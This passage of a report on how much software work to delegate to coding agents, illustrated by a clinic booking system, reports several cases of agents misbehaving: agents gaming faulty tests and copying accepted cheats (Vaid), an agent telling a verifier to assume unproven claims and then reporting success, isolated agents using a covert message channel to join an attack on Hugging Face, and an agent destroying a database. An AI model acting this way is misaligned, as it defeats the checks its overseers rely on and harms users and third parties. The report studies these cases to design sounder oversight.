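Scenarios catch faults between parts that work separately, as long as the other part is independent. If StrongDM's agents misread a service's documentation both when they copied the service and when they wrote the product, every scenario could pass and the real service could still reject the product's requests. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, an account of building security software with agents, Philipp (2026) warns that an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both,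 so the tests pass. Philipp guarded against this by connecting the software to established programs written by other people.

### Rules about structure

If an agent copies a booking app's slot calculation into three files, every booking test can still pass. Architecture rules, such as the one-way dependencies between layers in OpenAI's Codex-built product, can catch some structural faults that tests can't. These rules are very dependable within their scope because a forbidden dependency either exists or doesn't, so no model has to judge it.

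An agent can obey such a rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the clinics don't allow the booking page to read the patient database. The agent could copy patients' phone numbers into the booking service's own storage, which breaks no rule but leaves the clinics with two lists of phone numbers that will soon differ. Following the rule also doesn't show that the boundary is in the right place. Someone has to understand the system to choose the boundary, and to notice later if it no longer suits the clinics.

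### Review by other agents

A reviewing agent can look for faults that nobody listed in advance. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents should replace compulsory human review for most changes. An agent can examine the whole file, the tests and the history of every function at any hour, and can repair the faults it finds. Human reviewers of agent-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus also cites research at Microsoft, from before coding agents, which found that human reviews rarely caught deep logic errors. He would keep human review for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable.

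Current models seem good at spotting faults in small pieces of work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty chip designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs. But the models also rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones, depending on the model. A team whose reviewer rejects half of its good work will soon start overruling the reviewer, and may then overrule a justified objection. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed instructions can make this fault-finding worse, and that a model's explanation may not support its verdict.

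A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss one fault in ten. If their misses are unrelated, about one fault in a hundred will get past both. If their blind spots are identical, one in ten still will, so the second review adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an agent and a reviewer from the same model family have nearly identical blind spots, because they share training data and methods.

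Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested automated review on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those with a review by another company's model raised the figure to 56.7%, which still left more than two in five errors undetected. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from that model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The models were several months old by the end of 2026, and the program that matched findings to errors by location and keywords may have overlooked some correct findings.

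Models won't necessarily share fewer blind spots as they get stronger. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues that tested more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger and more accurate models were more alike.

A reviewing agent also needs a specification to compare the code with. Without one, it can only check whether the code is internally consistent. It could approve code that refuses every double booking, even if the clinics overbook on Mondays.

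### How cheating spreads among agents

Agents can also influence one another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that test's input.

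When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, yet 59 of 172 agents still cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

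The study gives a reason to doubt that agents fail independently, since one accepted shortcut in a repository can affect every agent that reads it. It doesn't show that agents approve bad work, because the AI reviewer did its job almost perfectly. A reviewing agent might still treat accepted shortcuts as the team's standard, but Vaid tested this influence only on agents writing code.

The effect depends heavily on the model, and most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a successful cheat never becomes an example.

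### What a proof leaves open

A formal proof covers every possible input, while tests cover only some. Someone states in a mathematical language what the code must do, and a program called a verifier checks that the code always does it. Companies have rarely used this method because experts took so long to write the proofs, but agents can now write many of them. Leo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, argues in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that work on certifying aircraft and medical devices could take weeks instead of years.

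In Philipp's project, agents wrote encryption and communication software, and the verifier confirmed 49,280 separate claims about it. One component took about six hours of supervision, while a junior programmer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one.

The agents still made serious mistakes. For SSH, a system for connecting securely to another computer, an agent put two of the values used to produce the encryption keys in the wrong order. The verifier confirmed every claim and the connection appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the software connected to OpenSSH, a widely used independent program. The proof was correct but didn't cover the order of the values, because nobody had specified it. For most of the collection, the verifier had shown only that the software didn't have certain errors, such as reading outside its own memory, not that it did what it was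 supposed to do.

An agent can also weaken the check. Early in the project, an agent that couldn't prove some claims added instructions telling the verifier to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and banned the practice. The agent later excluded parts of the code from checking instead. This is sometimes legitimate, so a person still has to judge each case.

Agents could write the specification as well as the proof, but they often leave things out. Ma and colleagues audited specifications that Claude had written from bug reports, and only 56% passed. The failures usually described part of the required behaviour correctly and omitted the rest. At the clinics, a specification might require that no two patients book the same slot, and the agent might prove that the booking code meets this requirement. A patient who moves an existing appointment could still take someone else's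 slot, because the specification didn't cover moving appointments.

Claude fixed no more bugs when it wrote a specification and proved that its code met the specification than when it fixed the bugs directly. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, the share of bugs Claude fixed rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. Less than half of that gain came from knowing, from the specification, which functions to change.

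Trying to prove code correct can expose a bad specification, because some errors make the proof impossible. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code written in Lean, found that proof attempts exposed the error only about half the time. Claude produced verified code for 34 of 81 faulty specifications. A missing rule is especially likely to go unnoticed, because code can easily satisfy a specification that is too weak. Claude succeeded with 13 of the 17 specifications that were too weak, but with only 21 of the other 64.

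An incomplete specification can reveal bugs, but it can't show that the software does everything its users need. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents wrote specifications and more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems for three real projects with almost no human work, and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

A proof also depends on software that it doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running an AI-written, verified version of the compression library zlib 105 million times to try to break it. The test found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find a fault in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and another in a part of the library that had no specification. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean's own checking, since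 fixed, that allowed it to accept a bogus short proof of the theorem.

Faults like these are much rarer than faults in ordinary code, and a verified booking system would be safer than one that had only passed its tests. But someone who knows how the clinics work would still have to read the specification and consider what happens when a patient moves an appointment. That person could skip thousands of lines of code, which supports leaving most of the code to agents.

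### Human review at agent speed

Few teams have proofs, and most still rely on people to review at least some changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had called for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer in June 2025. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

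The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before because the total number had tripled. But the share that no person reviewed grew from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote about as many comments each month as before and approved twice as many changes without comment.

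Public projects show similar signs. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared pull requests that agents and people opened in the same repositories between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025. Projects merged 9.6% of agents' pull requests within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of people's. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents by hand and found no sign in 79% of them that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any.

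Neither study shows that the code went unread. A programmer may watch an agent work, read the result and merge it as soon as the pull request opens. But a colleague who might have learned something by reviewing the change then misses that chance. If the Microsoft research was right that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors, AI reviewers may take over the search for them with little loss. The same research found that reviews were valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code easy to maintain. Monperrus expects agents to spread knowledge by explaining each change, but he accepts that teams may lose the informal conversations in which people learn what nobody writes down.

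The work left to people also seems to limit how much software teams release. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub and found that using the full range of AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by as much as 180%, but releases by only 30%. They attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release, though their study can't separate review from the other delays. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't estimate the effect of fully autonomous agents on releases, because those agents can't release software themselves.

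A team can remove the delay by letting agents approve changes, as the company with 802 developers began to do. The team then releases faster, but fewer people learn what has changed.

### What a low revert rate shows

He and colleagues looked for damage by counting reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, even as human review became thinner. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because if AI reviewers had been letting obviously broken code through, developers would probably have reverted much more of it.

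It is weaker evidence that the code was sound. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can undo the change that caused it, and people may discover a design mistake only after too much other code depends on it. Agents also make it easy to repair a bad change instead of undoing it. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at the company, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. The researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. However, developers weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature.

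The revert rate shows almost nothing about whether people understand the code. An engineer can undo a change without knowing why it failed, and a team that understands its system well might undo more changes because it notices more problems. To measure understanding, the company could have asked developers to predict what a change would do, or recorded how long they took to find a fault. He and colleagues had no data on outages, and they note that revert counts miss problems with maintainability.

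### Bainbridge's argument

Haldar drew on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper about automated industrial processes to warn that automation leaves people the rare, difficult failures and takes away the routine work that would prepare them. Bainbridge also wrote that operators are bad at watching for rare events, because people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. In an emergency, an operator who is out of practice must take over a process they haven't been following, just when it is doing something unusual.

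Suppose the clinics' booking system has 25 faults a year. An engineer who repairs them all gets practice about every two weeks. If an agent repairs 24 of them, the engineer handles only one a year, the one the agent couldn't fix. The clinics are better off on the other 24 nights, but on that night patients may wait longer than they would have before, because the engineer is out of practice.

Bainbridge also warned that the first operators of an automated plant may hide the problem, because they learned their skills by running it manually. Many of today's senior engineers likewise learned their skills before coding agents existed. A team could therefore delegate its repairs to agents for several years without trouble and find out how much skill it had lost only after those engineers left.

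The comparison with factories has limits. A chemical plant can't return to its state of an hour ago, but a software team can often restore the previous version without understanding the fault, and investigate later. An engineer can also ask a second agent to investigate. These options help much less when the fault has damaged stored data. If the system has been assigning patients to the wrong clinic since Tuesday, restoring Monday's code won't correct those appointments, and restoring Monday's data would delete every booking made since. Someone has to work out which appointments are wrong.

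### Outages and practice

It is hard to show that people's lack of understanding of agent-written code caused or prolonged an outage. Proving that an agent wrote the faulty line isn't enough, since people also write faulty lines, and engineers sometimes struggle with code they know well. An investigator would have to find out what the engineers knew before the outage and where they lost time.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote two people who work with agents. One, an Anthropic employee, says "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why." The other, an OpenAI researcher, barely looks at code any more. These remarks show that some engineers have lost track of their work, but not that this has caused a particular outage.

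An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how automated checks can miss what agents do together. As Russo recounts it, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test were supposed to work in isolation but found they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied their software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. An automated scorer judged each agent only on its own task. People had seen signs of the messages weeks earlier but didn't understand them in time. The incident shows that noticing a warning sign does little good unless someone understands the system well enough to interpret it. It isn't an example of the outage that Bainbridge's argument predicts, because the cause wasn't unread code in a product.

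Bainbridge recommended that operators practice, either by running the process manually for part of each shift or by using a simulator. Software teams can easily do something similar. The clinics could break a copy of the booking system a few times a year and have an engineer repair it without an agent. Bainbridge pointed out that such exercises can't cover a fault nobody has imagined, but the engineer would at least learn how the system processes a booking.

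Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, through what they call a comprehension audit. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. No single person has to know everything, but somebody in the group must thoroughly understand each part of the design and how the code behaves. If nobody does, work on that part stops until somebody learns it.

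The proposal is meant for companies that develop advanced AI, and stopping work would be too drastic for most software. A small team could follow Storey's milder suggestion for its most critical decisions and have colleagues explain changes to one another. At the clinics, the engineer who approved the change from five minutes to ten could explain to a colleague what happens to the slot if the patient closes the page after six minutes.

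## Which decisions each view would keep or delegate, from requirements to operations

When agents produce ten changes a day, colleagues can't explain every one to each other, so a team has to choose which decisions are worth explaining. The three views differ widely in their general principles, but they agree about some parts of the clinics' booking system and disagree sharply about others.

### Four questions about each decision

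Criticality is a useful start, but the team also needs to know what would happen if it got the decision wrong. Four questions cover most of this:

- How costly is the decision to reverse once patients are using the system?
- Would an automated check reveal a mistake before patients or staff noticed it?
- Does a good decision depend on knowledge from outside the repository?
- Whom would a mistake harm?

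The scores in this table are this reference's own. They apply to the clinics after online booking has opened, and the scores for another system could be quite different.

| Decision | Cost of reversal | Would a check reveal a mistake? | Knowledge outside the repository? | Whom would a mistake harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: can new patients book? | Low | No | Yes | Patients who can't get an appointment |
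| Quality targets: how many people can book at once? | Medium | Yes, once someone sets the number | Yes | Patients who can't load the page |
| Architecture and interfaces: is booking a separate service? | High | Only if code breaks a stated rule | Partly | Mainly the team, for years |
| Data model and retention: what does the system store, and for how long? | Very high | Rarely | Yes | Patients and staff |
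| Permissions: who can see an appointment? | Low for the code, but nobody can undo a disclosure | Only if someone has stated the rule | Yes | Patients |
| Dependencies: which company sends reminders? | Medium | Partly | Partly | Patients, if the company leaks their numbers |
| Internal code: does one function find the free slots? | Low | Usually | Rarely | Mainly the team |
| Tests: which cases do they cover? | Low | Rarely, because a missing test can't fail | Partly | Whoever the missed fault affects |
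| Deployment: do all clinics switch at once? | Low, unless stored data changes | Often | Partly | Patients at the clinics that switch |
| Incident response: restore old code or repair live data? | Low to very high | Partly | Often | Patients who are waiting |

Internal code is the only row where the answer to every question is reassuring, and it probably contains more decisions than all the other rows combined, which is a good argument for delegating most of the programming. But being easy to reverse isn't enough by itself to justify delegating a decision, since a change to the permissions is as easy to make as a change to the slot calculation.

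A company can give agents access to more of what its staff know, but it then has to keep that information accurate. After outages in its online shop in early 2026, Amazon said that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed its own systems for letting the error spread so widely, and said that AI-written code played no part in any of the outages.

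### What each view would do

| Decision | People understand the design and code | People decide the specification and architecture | People set goals and accept results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People decide | People decide | People decide |
| Quality targets | People set them and know how the code meets them | People set them | People set the ones they will judge the result by |
| Architecture and interfaces | People design them and write the first examples | Agents compare options and people choose | Agents choose, within any boundaries people impose |
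| Data model and retention | People decide and read any code that alters stored records | People decide what to keep and for how long | Agents decide how to meet the stated goals |
| Permissions | People decide and read the code | People write the rules and agents apply them | People state the main limits and agents fill in the rest |
| Dependencies | People examine each one | Agents choose from an approved list | Agents choose |
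| Internal code | People read it and write some of it | Agents write it | Agents write it |
| Tests | People read them and write the critical ones | People approve the conditions for accepting the result | People choose scenarios that the coding agent can't see |
| Deployment | Someone who understands the change releases it | Someone checks the conditions and approves | Someone accepts the result and agents do the rest |
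| Incident response | An engineer leads and agents help | Agents make approved repairs and engineers handle the rest | Agents respond first and call an engineer if they fail |

These columns simplify what people do. Zechner, for example, delegates work that agents can check for themselves, and OpenAI's Codex team imposed a stricter architecture than many companies that write code by hand.

Under all three views, people decide the software's purpose. The views also differ little on quality targets once somebody has supplied a number. Willison's *AI should help us produce better code* gives the example of a website that expects thousands of users at once. An agent can build a simulation of the site from one prompt and test whether a proposed technology can handle the load. The clinics could do the same for the morning when flu vaccinations open, but only the staff are likely to know that 2,000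 people tried to phone at eight o'clock last year.

The views disagree most openly about internal code, though a single bad choice there does little damage. The best reason for people to read that code is still to learn about the system, because they need that knowledge for decisions in other rows.

### What the system stores, and for how long

Willison points out that an agent can now fix a poorly chosen name throughout the code in the background. That gives people less reason to argue about names at the start.

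A test can confirm that the system deletes appointment records on schedule, but the right schedule depends on the law and on what the doctors and the clinics' insurer need. Suppose an agent adds a nightly job that deletes appointments after a year, because a smaller database is faster. The tests pass and the pages load more quickly, but two years later a patient complains about a missed diagnosis, and the clinics can't show which doctor the patient saw. If the agent keeps everything forever instead, anyone who breaks into the system gets a decade of appointments.

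Someone who favours delegation could treat this as a goal. The manager would tell the agent that the clinics must be able to show, for a certain number of years, who saw each patient, and the agent would design the database. This protects the clinics as well as a specification would, provided the manager thinks of the requirement. A manager who has just asked for online booking is more likely to be thinking about next week's patients than about a complaint in two years.

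Whichever view the clinics otherwise follow, a person should therefore list the facts they may need later and how long they need each one. An agent can choose the tables. Someone should also read any script that deletes or converts stored records, because such scripts are usually short and a mistake may be permanent.

### Who may see and change what

Permissions are easier for people to decide than they look. Suppose the system has five kinds of user (patients, parents, receptionists, doctors and the manager) and four actions (seeing, booking, moving and cancelling an appointment). That gives:

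5 × 4 = 20 combinations

The manager can answer 20 questions in an hour, with legal advice about sixteen-year-olds, and an agent can write a test for each answer. If the manager asks only for a system that "protects patients' privacy", the agent has to answer all 20 itself. The manager could log in as a parent to check the system, but would find only the mistakes in the cases they tried.

People who want to read the code can point to private information that leaks through another part of the system. The booking page might correctly hide a teenager's appointment from a parent while the reminder goes to an email address the whole family shares. All 20 tests would pass. An architecture rule that sends every request through one permission check wouldn't prevent the leak either, because the reminder service needs to read the appointment and the check would allow it.

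Someone who reads the reminder code might notice the problem, but so might a receptionist who knows which families share an address. The clinics need a person to trace the information from the database to everyone who receives it. That person can skip most of the code but has to look beyond the table of permissions.

### Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

None of the three views relies only on tests that an agent wrote for its own code. They differ over whether an independent check should come from a programmer who reads the tests, a manager who approves the acceptance conditions, or hidden scenarios.

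Aviation engineers dealt with a similar problem before coding agents existed. Aircraft manufacturers use software tools to build and check other software, and an error in a tool can put a fault in the aircraft or hide one. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) explains one safeguard. For tools in the two strictest classes, the people who developed a tool shouldn't write the cases for verifying it in use.

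The paper is informational and concerns people, so it doesn't settle whether a second agent would count as independent. A second agent could help the clinics with familiar problems, such as two patients booking in the same second, because programmers have written about them for decades. If nobody has written down that the clinics keep Friday afternoons free for emergencies, the agent is much less likely to test that rule.

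The manager can fill this gap without writing code by giving examples, such as "A patient moves from 10:30 to 11:00, and the 10:30 slot becomes free" or "Nobody can book online for Friday afternoon." Agents can turn these examples into tests and write the hundreds of other tests, as long as the coding agent can't alter the manager's examples to make its own code pass.

### Access to the live system

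An agent with access to a live system can do damage before anyone reviews its work. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* that the software engineer Alexey Grigorev lost his database while using Claude Code to update a new website.

In a smaller incident at Amazon in December 2025, a cloud service that shows customers their costs went down in one region. An engineer's account had broader permissions than expected, and according to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blames user error and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It now requires peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use, but The Stack notes that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers agents.

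Both accounts of the December incident support limiting what an account can do, since the limit works whether a person or an agent makes the mistake. The clinics could set their limits according to how easily they can undo each action:

| Action on the live booking system | Can the clinics undo it? | A reasonable rule for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Read error reports | Nothing to undo, if the reports leave out patients' details | Act alone |
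| Restart the service | Yes | Act alone |
| Restore the previous version of the code | Usually, unless the new version changed stored data | Act alone, then tell the engineer |
| Correct stored appointments | Only with a good backup | Ask an engineer first |
| Delete records or give someone new access | Often not | Ask an engineer first |

Someone who favours delegation can fairly object that approval causes delays. If bookings stop at two in the morning and the engineer takes half an hour to wake up and log in, patients can't book for that half hour. But the clinics can approve the first three actions in advance, so the agent may restore the service while the engineer sleeps. It needs to wait only when a hasty repair could do more harm than the outage.

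The engineer who approves a data repair also has to understand it. If the agent proposes to change 300 appointments, the engineer should at least know how it chose them and check several against another record, such as the confirmation emails.

### A throwaway prototype

Nearly every answer in the first table changes for prototypes, such as the two rough versions of the booking system that the receptionists tried with invented patients. The team can reverse any decision by deleting the program, and a mistake harms nobody. People still have to decide what they want to learn from the trial and keep the prototype away from real patients' data, but agents can decide the rest.

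The engineer James Phoenix argues in *Which Code Is Allowed to Be Understood by Nobody* (2026) that the expected lifetime of code should determine how well people understand it. For code that a team will soon discard, Phoenix recommends not requiring anyone to understand it.

Phoenix mainly warns that nobody announces when code stops being disposable. A receptionist might find the prototype handy and keep using it for one doctor's appointments. Six months later the clinic depends on it, though nobody decided it should and the code hasn't changed. Phoenix suggests regularly listing every part of a system that people rely on and asking which parts nobody has understood in the past six months. He also expects the damage to appear gradually, as teams overrun their estimates by more and more.

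How long software will be used helps a team judge how much people need to know for future changes, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the software can do now. A prototype that uses real phone numbers for one afternoon can leak all of them, while the clinics might use the same staff-rota program for ten years without serious risk. The team should consider harm separately, and give a prototype a deletion date so that someone has to decide whether to keep it.

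Participants in the focus group reported by van Heesch and colleagues expected "demo software" to be everywhere, much of it made by people who aren't engineers. One participant was "very scared" of banking and medical apps made the same way.

### Software that can kill people

Suppose the clinics add a feature that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and ranks the patients by urgency. If the code ranks them wrongly, a patient with chest pain might wait behind someone with a sore knee. The ranking function is internal code that a programmer could fix in a minute, but the possible harm would now justify having a person check it closely.

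Aviation has a formal system for making this kind of distinction. DO-178C, the main guidance for software on aircraft, assigns software to one of five levels. As Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, explain, the level depends on the worst effect that faulty behaviour could have on the aircraft. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, published by a company that sells tools for testing such software, counts the objectives a manufacturer must meet at each level:

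| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Objectives that require independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

According to *DAL A*, an online summary of the guidance, independent verification requires someone other than the author of a requirement or piece of code to check it. An automated tool can sometimes provide this independence, but if it replaces human review, the manufacturer must qualify it by producing evidence that it works reliably.

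This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the human reviewer. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, takes a similar approach to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, EASA thinks an organisation that relies on the output for safety should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. A manufacturer could therefore let an agent draft code, and focus on verifying that code instead of qualifying the agent.

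Qualifying the agent would be much harder. Charrier (2026), who works for the software company Wind River, points out in *AI-Based Tooling* that AI tools give probabilistic results, while the qualification process is designed for predictable ones. He also asks whether anyone can estimate how often such a tool will miss a fault or report a false one. He thinks a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

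ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a presentation from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800) and a draft standard on AI and functional safety (ISO 22440). The draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. An aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, was due by the end of 2026.

A human reviewer's presence alone doesn't make software safe. EASA says this about AI systems in general, and wants the people who oversee them to have training, clear responsibilities and a realistic way to intervene. Reviewers can also be too suspicious of AI. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) considers both excessive trust in language models and unwarranted rejection of them in safety-critical engineering, and concludes that the models are useful but a significant source of risk without safeguards.

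The aviation levels show that a single industry can use all three views. At Level A, people or qualified tools must check the work in great detail. At Level E, the guidance sets no objectives, so a team could leave nearly everything to agents.

### Rules that open-source projects have adopted

Many open-source projects accept code from strangers, so they have had to decide what to ask of contributors who use agents. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, found AI policies in 245 of 2,000 popular projects on GitHub and added 36 more from other well-known projects and organisations.

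| What the 281 policies say | Share |
|---|---|
| Permit or encourage AI-assisted code | 83.3% |
| Forbid AI-assisted code | 14.9% |
| Require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding or testing the code | 67.3% |
| Require contributors to disclose their use of AI | 48.8% |
| Hold the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |

Most of these rules are new. Russo found that only 7 of 316 projects that received agents' pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025 had a stated policy on such contributions at the time. More than half, 169, had a context file, so projects were much more likely to give agents instructions than to set rules for accepting their work. Russo and Hora and colleagues selected projects differently, so a growth rate can't be calculated from their two studies. But Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, and contributors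 created 84 of them in 2026.

Some policies require as much understanding as Naur might have wanted. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) reports that contributors to Ghostty, a terminal program, must be able to explain, without AI's help, their changes and how these affect the rest of the system. A few projects require much less. One browser extension doesn't require contributors to understand every line an agent writes.

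The policies of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, are closer to Ghostty's. Under its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should understand and be able to defend everything they submit, and maintainers can reject work from anyone who can't. Its *AI Coding Assistants* document allows only a person to sign the statement certifying that a contribution is legally acceptable. An AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, write a fix and test it, but must leave the submission to a person.

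LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler software, requires contributors to read all AI-generated code before requesting a review, and to be able to answer questions about it. It bans agents that act in its public spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains build files. It also forbids using AI on tasks labelled "good first issue", because it keeps these simple tasks for newcomers to learn from.

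LLVM says it requires human review mainly to save reviewers' time, so these rules support the case for people understanding the code less strongly than they seem to. Anyone can now produce a long contribution in minutes, and a maintainer, often a volunteer, may need hours to check it. LLVM therefore wants each contribution to be worth more than the time it takes to review. A company that pays its reviewers and can talk to its programmers may reasonably choose different rules.

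Projects also have trouble enforcing a requirement that contributors understand their code. A contributor can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot and send back the answer, a practice LLVM discourages. None of these studies tested whether projects with strict policies end up with better software or better-informed contributors.

### Approval inside companies

Amazon denies requiring senior approval for AI-assisted code, although it became the best-known example of a company with such a rule. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior engineers there would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes both the report and Amazon's denial, and the company later repeated that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It has confirmed a peer-review rule for production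 access.

The rule described in the report would have been a crude way to choose which changes need review. At the clinics, a junior programmer who used an agent to correct a heading on the staff rota would have to wait for approval, while a senior programmer could change who can see patients' appointments without asking anyone. Requiring a second person for any change to permissions or stored records would cover the more dangerous change, no matter who or what wrote the code.
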